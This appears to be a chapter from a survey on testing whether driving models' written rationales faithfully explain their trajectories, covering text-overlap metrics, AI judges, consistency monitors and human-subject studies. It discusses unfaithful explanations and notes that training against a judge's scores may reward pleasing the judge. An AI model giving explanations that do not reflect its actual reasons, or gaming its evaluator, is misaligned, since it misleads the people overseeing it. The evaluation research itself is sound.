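Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in Alpamayo-1.5. They placed obstacles in a simulated road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear. The car always stopped when the model generated its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The contrast between the obstacles is clear, but four trials per condition are too few to estimate a crash rate, and the unfamiliar images probably gave the text more influence than it would have on a real road.

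Nguyen and colleagues also show that letting the rationale influence the trajectory does not always make the car safer. When the trajectory depends on the text, the text is a better guide to the model's behaviour, but a false statement can cause a crash. ORION often described objects that were not there. Its trajectory depended only weakly on what the text meant, which partly protected it from these errors but also made the text a poor explanation of its driving.

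A test in clear daylight could therefore miss an influence that appears at night or in fog, when the images are less informative. Testers could darken or blur the images in stages and repeat the same edits to the stated reasons at each stage, to find how poor the view has to be before a false sentence changes what the car does. Hiding the images completely would be too extreme, since no car should drive blind and the model may behave strangely.

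## Human annotators and AI judges as graders of written explanations

A tester needs access to the model's internals to edit a rationale and rerun the model. It is easier to grade the text, either by comparing it with an answer that a person wrote or by asking a person or another AI model whether it fits the scene and the trajectory. Testers can grade thousands of rationales at a time this way, but a rationale can get a good grade for several reasons, and most of them don't show that it is faithful.

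### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU, which began in machine translation, looks at runs of one to four words. If *p*₁ is the share of single words in the answer that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on, then for two sentences of equal length

BLEU = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼.

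Suppose the reference is "The car is slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing the road" and the model writes the same sentence with "cyclist" in place of "pedestrian". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, which give a BLEU of 0.73 out of 1. "Braking for someone on foot ahead" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

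*DriveLM* (2023), a large set of questions and answers about driving scenes, describes several refinements. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, here 11 of the 12. METEOR also accepts word stems and synonyms, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the data. SPICE breaks each sentence into objects, attributes and relationships. Naming the wrong road user lowers the score more under SPICE, but the sentence still gets credit for the car and the road.

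*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives real examples from questions about short driving videos. One model answered that the traffic lights were red when they were green, and its answer scored 329 on CIDEr, above the average of 268 for one group of human labellers. When the reference was "None", the correct answer "There are no cars driving in my direction" scored 0.11.

### Judges that compare meaning

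Marcu and colleagues at the driving company Wayve trained a small text classifier, Lingo-Judge, to replace these scores. It takes the question, a human answer and the model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, and the final score is the higher of the two probabilities. Lingo-Judge gave the answer with the wrong traffic-light colour a probability of 0.05 and the answer that there were no cars 0.96.

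The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 95% of individual answers held out of its training. Ranking 15 models and two groups of human labellers by their average scores from the judge gave a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by human grades, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.94 with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.84 with BLEU.

BLEU barely distinguishes "red" from "green", yet it ranks whole models fairly well, because better models tend both to be right more often and to share more words with the reference. A high correlation across models therefore reveals little about how well a metric judges single answers. A ranking is enough for a team choosing between two models, but an engineer who wants to know whether a particular rationale is right needs a metric that is accurate on individual answers.

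That accuracy fell when Lingo-Judge graded unfamiliar writing styles. On answers from Fuyu, a general-purpose vision-language model, it agreed with people only 65% of the time. It rated 45.4% of Fuyu's answers as correct, compared with 17.7% for people, and ranked Fuyu above a version of the LLaVA model that people had rated higher. Long, mostly wrong answers were the main problem. Lingo-Judge also receives no video. When the reference was "There is no zebra crossing", it accepted the answer that no vehicles were stopped at the zebra crossing.

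GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake when it gave credit to an answer with the wrong traffic-light colour and explained that the colour was accurate. Its instructions to be compassionate and to reward partly correct answers may have contributed. The wording of a judge's instructions is part of the test, so researchers need to publish it.

*DriveLM* gave ChatGPT-3.5 the reference and the model's answer and asked for a mark out of 100. It used this mark as its main score because the older scores disagreed with each other. For example, when a model could use its own earlier answers as context, BLEU rose from 51.9 to 53.1 while ROUGE-L fell from 66.8 to 65.6. This is a good reason to doubt the older scores, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's marks were right. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) used a similar judge, GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics covering correctness, coherence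 and whether the explanation fitted the final answer.

Papers from 2026 use newer judges but still validate them in very different ways. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses a language model to compare a driving model's reasoning with human-written steps and score it from 1 to 10 on criteria such as common sense, obedience to traffic rules and missing details. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) uses GLM-4.7 to score answers about hypothetical changes to a scene. Three researchers scored a small sample without knowing which model had written each answer or how GLM-4.7 had scored it, and the study concluded that GLM-4.7 approximated their average score well.

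*CausalDriveBench* averaged the scores of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice between them made little difference. People might still disagree with both judges, because two language models can overlook the same errors.

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave its judge a narrower task. For each answer about an unusual event, the judge decided yes or no on whether it matched the reference on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. The researchers compared several candidate judges with people on 100 responses, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

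κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The best judge, DeepSeekV3, reached a κ of 0.96. If half the verdicts were "yes", that would mean about two disagreements in 100. Answering a yes-or-no question about a definite fact is probably easier to do reliably than scoring common sense out of ten.

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would not test faithfulness, because the reference explanation gives a human driver's reasons for acting, or what an annotator thinks those reasons were. The labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* are stricter than most, because they tie each rationale to a specific decision and admit only the factors that motivated it, but these are still the factors behind a person's driving. As with labels for heatmaps, if the reference names a pedestrian but the model reacts only to brake lights, the judge would accept "a pedestrian is crossing"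 as correct and mark the model down for truthfully naming the brake lights.

### Checking rationales against the scene

A grader can do without a reference and compare the rationale with the scene itself. Yu and colleagues did this for DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 rationales and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5. They ran the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, and selected scenes and decisions for variety. Annotators judged each rationale from the camera images, the video up to that moment and the car's position, without looking at the planned trajectory. A rationale counted as reliable only if it met three criteria:

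- Scene grounding: everything it cites to justify the manoeuvre is accurate and visible.
- Action safety: the manoeuvre it proposes would be safe in the actual scene.
- Logical coherence: the facts it cites plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

Of the 150 rationales, 100 passed and 50 failed. Among the failures, 43 had grounding errors, seven contained unsafe proposals and six were incoherent; six rationales failed on two counts. One had the car keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Another had the car nudging left, towards an oncoming car.

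Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre.

| Stated decision | Reliable rationales |
|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The written explanations were weakest where the model had to infer which lane was which, where its route went or whether a gap was open. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the overall failure rate of one-third is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary driving.

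Under their strict grounding criterion, a claim that the vehicle ahead is slower fails if the images do not clearly show the difference in speed, so a statement can fail for lack of support even if it is true. A poorly grounded rationale can also still be faithful, as Motional's test with the nonexistent stopped vehicle showed.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, automated the comparison for the earlier model, Alpamayo-R1. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded clips and searched the 300 rationales for keywords naming ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action. They then compared the named objects with labelled objects near the car:

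entity fidelity = objects both named and present / (objects named + relevant objects not named).

The average was 35.3% over the 282 outputs that had labelled objects. In 94 of them, the rationale left out a pedestrian who counted as relevant. Mayumu and colleagues call these missed pedestrians a critical blind spot.

The formula, however, penalises a rationale for being selective. Suppose a car slows for the vehicle ahead while another car drives alongside and someone walks along the pavement. A rationale that names only the vehicle ahead scores 1/3, although that vehicle may be the only reason the car slowed. A pedestrian counts as relevant when within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which includes many people who don't affect the plan. NVIDIA trained the model on rationales that deliberately include only the factors behind the decision, so low scores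 are partly an expected result of that training.

The same method is lenient about objects that the text does name. Mayumu and colleagues found invented objects in only 8.9% of outputs and confirmed 98.1% of references to a lead vehicle. Their rule confirms such a reference if any vehicle ahead is less than four metres to either side. Lanes are often about 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the next lane can pass as the lead vehicle, an error that Yu and colleagues' annotators caught. The two studies tested different models, but the difference in method alone could explain much of the gap between 8.9% and the 29% of DriveAlignBench rationales with a grounding failure.

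### Checking rationales against the trajectory

Mayumu and colleagues also used fixed rules to test reasoning-action consistency. If the text says "stop", for example, the planned speed must end below 0.5 m/s. They report an average consistency of 48.3%, and the trajectory failed the test in 37.9% of the cases where the text said the car would stop.

Some of those failures may be ordinary stops that take longer than the planned 6.4-second trajectory. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² would still be moving at 2.2 m/s when the trajectory ended. The average is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The four manoeuvres with published figures passed between 62% and 100% of the time, and the total of 78 mismatches is 26% of 300 outputs. The average may count outputs that the rules could not check as failures.

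Nudges and lane keeping passed the check every time. Mayumu and colleagues attribute this to a trajectory decoder that handles sideways movement better than speed. But Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1's trajectories ended on the side named in the text only about half the time. Bends in the road distort that result, but the perfect score is also suspicious. The published rules define stopping, slowing and turning but not nudging or lane keeping, so the check for those two manoeuvres may be too loose for any trajectory to fail it.

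Yu and colleagues used the 100 reliable rationales to compare three automatic methods for detecting when a trajectory is inconsistent with the text. Human annotators had labelled 26 of the trajectories as inconsistent. The simplest method matched about 200 phrases to labels such as "stop" and derived the same kinds of label from the trajectory. The other two gave an AI judge the rationale and a description of the trajectory and asked for a score from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (clearly consistent). A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm.

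The basic description listed the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds, relative to its initial heading. The lane-aware version added the car's distance from the centre of its lane. To find the lane, the software listed the routes the car could take on the map and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the trajectory.

One scene shows why adding lane information matters. Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was that it would nudge left because of a trash bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the starting line because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a contradiction when given only the basic description, but not when given the lane information as well. The endpoint test that Manalu and colleagues used would also have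 wrongly flagged a contradiction.

Yu and colleagues summarised performance with the F1 score. If *TP* is the number of inconsistent trajectories that raise an alarm, *FP* the number of consistent ones that do, and *FN* the number of inconsistent ones that do not, then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

| Judge | F1, basic | F1, lane-aware | False alarms among 74 consistent trajectories, basic → lane-aware | Missed among 26 inconsistent trajectories, basic → lane-aware |
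|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 → 22 | 5 → 3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 → 16 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 → 4 | 8 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 → 7 | 7 → 5 |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on one graphics processor, did better with lane information than the much stronger Opus 5.5 did without it. The phrase-matching rules scored 0.38, lower than the 0.41 that raising an alarm on every trajectory would have scored.

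All four judges improved substantially with lane information, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, which is the effect lane information should have. Yu and colleagues also adapted the judges' instructions and worked examples to the new information, so the added data may not explain all of the improvement. Choosing the lane to fit the trajectory can also make contradictions harder to detect. If the text says to go straight and the car takes the exit, the software may select the exit lane and report that the car is well centred. The judge would then have to notice the contradiction from the change in heading.

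Other errors remained because the judges had no information about other road users. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B rejected an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead because the car sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s. Its input did not include the actual gap, and the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe. Judges could also be too literal, as when Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second.

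Speed matters for a judge running in a moving car, because Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. With lane information, Jev 1.14, which chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, took about that long but had the lowest F1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds and Qwen3.5-4B took 30.5. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of inconsistencies it caught from 88% to 60%.

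### Inconsistency as a sign of danger

Annotators also labelled each trajectory as safe or unsafe. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts with the exact binomial method, which suits small numbers.

| Human label | Unsafe trajectories | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the text | 7 of 26 | 27% | 12% to 48% |
| Consistent with the text | 2 of 74 | 3% | 0.3% to 9% |

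Inconsistent trajectories were unsafe ten times as often as consistent ones, though this ratio is very uncertain (95% interval roughly 2 to 45). If consistency and safety were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 samples (Fisher's exact test), so the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. Two annotators first worked through 20 pairs together to settle the criteria. One then labelled the remaining 130, and the other independently labelled only ten of those. They agreed on consistency and safety for all ten and on reliability for nine. Perfect agreement on ten pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. On a separate group of difficult scenes, a second annotator agreed on consistency in 14 of 18 cases and on reliability in 13 of 19.

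The result is sensitive to a few labels. If two of the seven unsafe, inconsistent trajectories were really consistent, the shares would become 21% and 5%, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100. The annotators could also see the text when they judged safety. They were told to ignore it, but a trajectory may look more dangerous because it contradicts a sensible plan.

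Part of the association between inconsistent and unsafe trajectories comes from how the rationales were selected. Every rationale in the reliable group had already passed a check that its manoeuvre was safe, so a trajectory that departed from it was more likely to be unsafe. When a rationale proposes a dangerous manoeuvre, an inconsistent trajectory may be safer. Yu and colleagues found 17 unsafe trajectories among all 150, which leaves eight among the 50 with unreliable rationales, a rate of 16% compared with 9% in the reliable group. A car on the road would have no human annotator to remove the unreliable rationales first.

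Checking for inconsistency between a plan and its text catches many dangerous plans but also flags many harmless ones. The lane-aware judge based on Opus 5.5 flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds flagged four of the unsafe plans and 33 of the safe ones. Yu and colleagues then collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, ten of them inconsistent with their text. The lane-aware judges flagged seven to ten of the 15, and lane information gave no clear advantage. A consistency check can't be expected to catch a plan that matches its text but leads to a collision.

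### Five checks along the chain of reasoning

A trajectory can match the last sentence of a rationale while the earlier sentences are wrong or irrelevant. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* began with a human evaluation of this problem. For 200 recorded scenes, an annotator compared the text an Alpamayo model produced before and after reinforcement learning. The annotator recorded whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

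Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so a more accurate trajectory is poor evidence of better reasoning. The two were still somewhat related, since sideways position improved most reliably when the text also improved. The comparison cannot show whether the text influenced the trajectory before or after training, because training changed the whole model.

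The researchers then divided a model's output into a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen action such as "yield, keep lane", and a trajectory. They defined five checks: the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, the action follows from the justification, the trajectory carries out the action, and the trajectory also fits the justification directly. If each check *R* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

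trace consistency = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅,

so one failure makes the total zero.

They offer a proof that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They define a faithful model as one in which each step depends only on the step before it, so the image can affect the trajectory only through the text. In such a model, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. They argue that if each step comes from the previous one, it must also be consistent with it, so a perfect judge would pass the model on all five checks. Consistency is not sufficient because a model can write a flawless chain of reasoning but compute its trajectory directly from the images.

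The second half of the argument is sound, and ORION is an example of high agreement between text and action with little dependence on what the text means. The first half also has to assume that the model draws sensible conclusions from its own text. If the words "the light is red" caused a model to accelerate the car, the text would control the action, yet the checks would fail. The definition of faithfulness is also very strict. "Yield, keep lane" does not specify where the lane goes, so any competent model has to use the images again to place its trajectory, which the definition would class as unfaithful.

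To apply the checks at scale, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and compared it with four annotators on 100 outputs. The table omits cases where the annotators split two to two.

| Check | Gemini agreed with the majority | κ, Gemini and majority | Average κ between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 78 of 90 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Justification fits scene | 79 of 91 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
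| Action follows from justification | 90 of 95 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory carries out action | 83 of 94 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Trajectory fits justification | 83 of 94 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% of cases in each of the top two rows, but κ was much lower for the justification. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 72% for the justification, compared with 58% for the description. The annotators also disagreed with one another more about what the image showed than about whether a trajectory matched a stated action, so their labels are a less reliable standard for grounding than for consistency.

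Errors accumulate when an output has to pass all five checks. If Gemini's mistakes were independent, all five of its verdicts would match the majority only about 56% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a confusing scene is likely to cause several mistakes at once. The second check is also defined as comparing the justification with the model's own description, but Gemini was told to compare it with the image and ignore the description, so a justification could contradict the description and still pass.

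The researchers used Gemini's verdicts on 40,000 outputs to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. A quarter of the outputs came from the driving model and a quarter from separately annotated drives. The researchers introduced deliberate errors into the rest by swapping parts between scenes or having Gemini rewrite one step. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives passes and failures equal weight, was 0.87 on 250 unseen examples.

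Pinocchio then supplied part of the reward for training a driving model. The reward combined trajectory accuracy, a bonus for the correct format and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five consistency probabilities. Because the logarithm of a number near zero is large and negative, a single bad step could outweigh four good ones. The next table gives the results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on scenes in the United States.

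| Training reward | Average trajectory error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| AI judge's comparison with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Trajectory accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio improved consistency between the text and the trajectory the most, but slightly reduced accuracy. Comparison with reference reasoning worked better for the two checks that depend on the scene. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Human grades for a sample of the trained model's outputs would help to separate this effect from a real improvement in consistency.

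In a final test, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Gemini then judged whether each model's text and trajectory both responded to the hazard for the same reason. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

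## Testing what people understand from an explanation

A rationale can fit the scene and match the trajectory without teaching its reader anything about the car. To test what people have learned, researchers give them tasks with right answers, such as predicting what the car will do, finding a fault in the model or answering questions about a drive. Asking people to rate their own understanding is easier, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure only opinions. They criticize researchers for often calling an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its purpose.

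### Predicting what the car will do

The most direct measure is simulatability, which is a difference between two scores:

simulatability = accuracy of predictions with explanations − accuracy without them.

The second score matters because people can predict a lot from ordinary driving knowledge. They can also score well by always guessing the most common outcome. If the car drives on in 90% of scenes, someone who always answers "drives on" scores 90%.

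The result depends heavily on which scenes the researcher picks. In the earlier example, a model brakes only for the brake lights ahead while its screen shows "a pedestrian is crossing". One participant believes this explanation, while another has seen no explanation and guesses whenever a scene contains only the brake lights or only the pedestrian.

| Scene | What the car does | Prediction with the explanation | Prediction without it |
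|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and brake lights | Brakes | Right | Right |
| Pedestrian only | Drives on | Wrong | Right half the time |
| Brake lights only | Brakes | Wrong | Right half the time |
| Neither | Drives on | Right | Right |

Over all four scenes, the explanation lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%, so its simulatability is −25 points. If the test contains only the first and last scenes, both participants score 100% and simulatability is zero. A test built from ordinary traffic, where the two cues usually appear together, could therefore make a misleading explanation appear to have no effect.

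Participants can also find the answer in the explanation itself. Anyone who reads "braking for a pedestrian" can say that the car will brake. Gyevnar and Towers point out that each prediction task therefore rules out some explanations. If people have to predict the next action, the explanation cannot mention that action, although a passenger might want to know it. If they have to work out what change would alter the decision, the explanation cannot be a counterfactual image, because the image shows that change.

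One remedy is to have participants study some explained examples and then predict the model's output for new scenes without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study outside driving, used two phases to measure whether people predicted better after seeing explanations. If the same people complete both phases, some of the improvement may come from practice, so the design also needs a group that repeats the task without explanations.

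Another remedy is counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which participants see the original input, output and explanation, then predict what the model will do with an altered input. A tester could show the braking scene with its explanation, erase the brake lights and ask whether the car would still brake. The explanation does not contain the answer, so the prediction depends on what the participant thinks caused the braking.

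Some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) had Claude 3.5 choose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options in 10 driving scenarios, with and without explanations. This costs less than a human study, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make such predictions without using the explanation. A language model's score is also not evidence of what a passenger would learn.

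### Counterfactual images and a planted flaw

A model's real reasons are usually unknown, so researchers sometimes plant a flaw in the model and test whether people can find it. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined such a test with a prediction task.

OCTET produces counterfactual images. It represents a street scene as 40 "blobs", many of which correspond to objects, and adjusts their positions and appearance until the model's decision changes. The user study used a classifier that predicted from a single image whether the car could turn right. Cars on the right are a sensible reason not to turn, but Zemni and colleagues trained the classifier so that cars on the left also affected its prediction.

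They recruited 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning and split them at random into two groups of 20. The online test had three parts:

1. Everyone studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions. One group also saw a counterfactual image for each.
2. Everyone predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images, with no explanations.
3. Everyone described in their own words what had driven their choice on one further image, and any odd behaviour they had noticed in the classifier.

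The design prevents people from scoring well through driving knowledge alone. In each set of images, the classifier was right half the time and wrong half the time, with equal numbers of each kind of error, so someone who always gave the correct answer about the road would score 50% at predicting the classifier. The group without explanations scored 52.5%, so 16 examples had taught them very little. The group with explanations scored 70%, so simulatability was 17.5 points. The published *p*-value of 0.0028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 29 points, assuming a two-sided test. Because Zemni and colleagues chose so many images that the classifier got wrong, the 70% does not estimate how well people would predict the classifier in ordinary traffic.

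The two groups differed more on the flaw. Thirteen of the 20 people who had seen counterfactual images mentioned the left side in their answers, compared with none of the other 20. Zemni and colleagues counted answers that contained the word "left". This could credit someone who used the word without understanding the flaw, and it would miss someone who wrote that cars "on either side" mattered. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 13 to zero. An automatic test might have found the flaw in the counterfactual images, but it would not have shown that seven of the 20 people who saw them, about a third, would miss it.

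The group without explanations also saw half as many images. A third group, shown altered images unrelated to the decision, would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of extra material and attention. The result also comes from people who already knew how classifiers fail. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts saw examples of crashes by a simulated highway-driving agent, with explanations of how they happened, and answered 10 test questions. Counterfactual explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failures. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise, but OCTET's result is weak evidence that passengers would benefit.

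OCTET would suit engineers better, since each image takes about 28 seconds to make. Zemni and colleagues used it to examine a scene in which a classifier did not choose to stop even though the car ahead had its brake lights on. They found, unexpectedly, that the classifier would have chosen to stop if another vehicle had also shown brake lights. An engineer could follow up a finding like this.

### Correcting a wrong belief about a real car

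Motional's tests of CW-Net, the planner with a layer of named concepts, started from beliefs that a safety driver already held. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes three such beliefs. Two concerned the traffic cone and the cyclist discussed earlier. The third concerned why the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed the concept "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the concept weakened and the car set off.

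This is close to an ideal test of understanding, because the driver could draw a prediction from the display and check it on the real car. But it involved only one driver, and moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked vehicles would have been a cleaner test.

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group received the CW-Net explanations and the other received generic text as a control. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 with the generic text, a very large difference (Cohen's *d* = 1.58).

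The ratings show that people gave up a wrong belief, or at least held it less firmly, but not that they could predict the car's behaviour. A participant who read that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle could reject the traffic cone as the cause simply by trusting the text. Asking participants whether the car would stop again once the cone was gone would have tested whether they could use the explanation, and the track test had already shown the correct answer.

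Drivers using this display also need to know not to read the concepts it shows as facts about the road. On held-out data, the concept classifier had a precision of 23%, so most of the concepts it reported did not match the labelled situation.

### Answers to passengers' questions

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first investigated what passengers would ask a self-driving car. Seventeen people watched six 30-second driving videos and typed over 300 questions to the car, while a hidden researcher typed the replies. About 24% of the questions were about the aftermath of an incident, such as whether anyone was hurt and what the car would do next, and 23% were about what self-driving cars can do and how they work. A heatmap would answer few of these questions.

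In the second study, 83 people watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes. Some also read an explanation, some could question a language model from the GPT-3 family playing the car, and some did both. After each video they took a multiple-choice quiz about what had happened, and at the end they took another about AI in driving.

| Group | Median score, events in the videos | Median score, AI in driving |
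|---|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 | 64 |
| Video and questions | 58.33 | 64 |
| Video and written explanation | 65.07 | 64 |
| Video, written explanation and questions | 65.07 | 68 |

In the table, most of the improvement in comprehension that Molaei and colleagues attribute to interactive explanations comes from the written explanation. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference to scores on the first quiz, either alone or when added to the text. One reason is that people asked mostly about things the quiz did not cover. Only 42% of questions in the group without the written explanation were about the events in the video, and 29% in the group with it.

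Participants could also score well on the quiz by remembering the written explanations, because Molaei and colleagues drew both the explanations and the correct answers from the same set of expert annotations of the videos. The quiz is therefore a fair test of whether passengers can take in an account of an incident, which would be useful after a crash, but it does not test whether they understand a driving model.

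There was no driving model to understand. Participants were told that the car in the videos was autonomous, but the videos came from a study of people driving their own cars. In one video, the driver had looked away to search the glove compartment. The language model turned notes on incidents like this into explanations from the car's point of view, and one reply attributed a near-crash to the car's attention being elsewhere. Molaei and colleagues report that every participant wrongly answered that autonomous vehicles cannot recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. Participants may have learned this from the videos, since they had just watched six incidents that they thought involved an autonomous car.

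The evidence that answering questions improved general knowledge of AI is weak. The overall difference between groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). In the group with the highest score, only 48% of the language model's answers to questions that were not about the video were correct, so it is hard to credit them with the improvement.

### The explanations people write and prefer

People also bring their own ideas of what a good explanation is. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to write explanations and 382 others to rate them. Each writer watched seven of 14 short animations, which showed traffic from above with one car in blue. They then answered four questions about the blue car:

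- What did it do?
- Why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal?
- How did the situation influence it to take them?
- What changes to the scenario would make it act differently?

The second question asks for a purpose, the third for a mechanism and the fourth for a counterfactual. The resulting dataset, Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD), contains 1,347 usable answers and 5,222 ratings of the 986 answers that gave more than a description. Each rater watched one scenario and judged 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. Gyevnar and colleagues combined the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

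Raters scored explanations that gave a purpose or mechanism slightly higher than counterfactual ones (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The best predictor of an explanation's quality rating was how much raters thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Writers mentioned purposes even when they weren't asked to, and 38% of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "waited to". Telling half the writers that the blue car was self-driving made no difference to the quality ratings.

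The low ratings for counterfactuals may come partly from the question that writers answered. They could name any change that would produce different behaviour, so a correct answer didn't have to give the reason for what the car actually did. Raters then judged the answers as explanations of the car's actual behaviour.

These results measure preference, since participants didn't have to predict anything. The cars were animations, so there was no driving model for an explanation to describe faithfully. In the braking example, "it stopped to let the pedestrian cross" would probably please raters without helping them predict what the car would do on an otherwise empty road. Counterfactuals did help people predict a model's behavior in OCTET, but those counterfactuals were images and the participants had technical knowledge. The HEADD explanations would need their own prediction test to show whether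 the popular ones are also the most useful.

### Awareness of the road and awareness of the model

Safety drivers need to understand the situation around them as well as the car. Researchers divide this situation awareness into three levels: perception (noticing what is there), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (anticipating what will happen next). Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, apply the same levels to a car's decisions: what it is doing, why, and what it would do if the scene changed. Questions about the car's decisions are easy to confuse with questions about the situation around it.

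| Level | Question about the road | Question about the model | How to answer the second without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where is the pedestrian? | What is the car doing? | Feel it brake |
| Comprehension | Is she about to cross our path? | Why is it braking? | Repeat the sentence on the screen |
| Projection | Where will she be in three seconds? | Would it brake if the car ahead were not braking? | Assume it drives like a careful person |

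Only the last method is likely to fail, and only if the model behaves differently from a careful person in the scenes the researcher chose. The questions about the road don't test faithfulness, because any accurate hazard warning can improve the answers.

The standard objective test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screen, asks questions at each level of situation awareness, and checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) cautions that these interruptions may not suit a continuous task like driving. The method also needs many questions to give precise results. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts for people doing other things in an autonomous car, asked each question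 about 30 to 80 times in total, which left some experimental conditions with fewer than 10 answers. If seven out of 10 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 93%.

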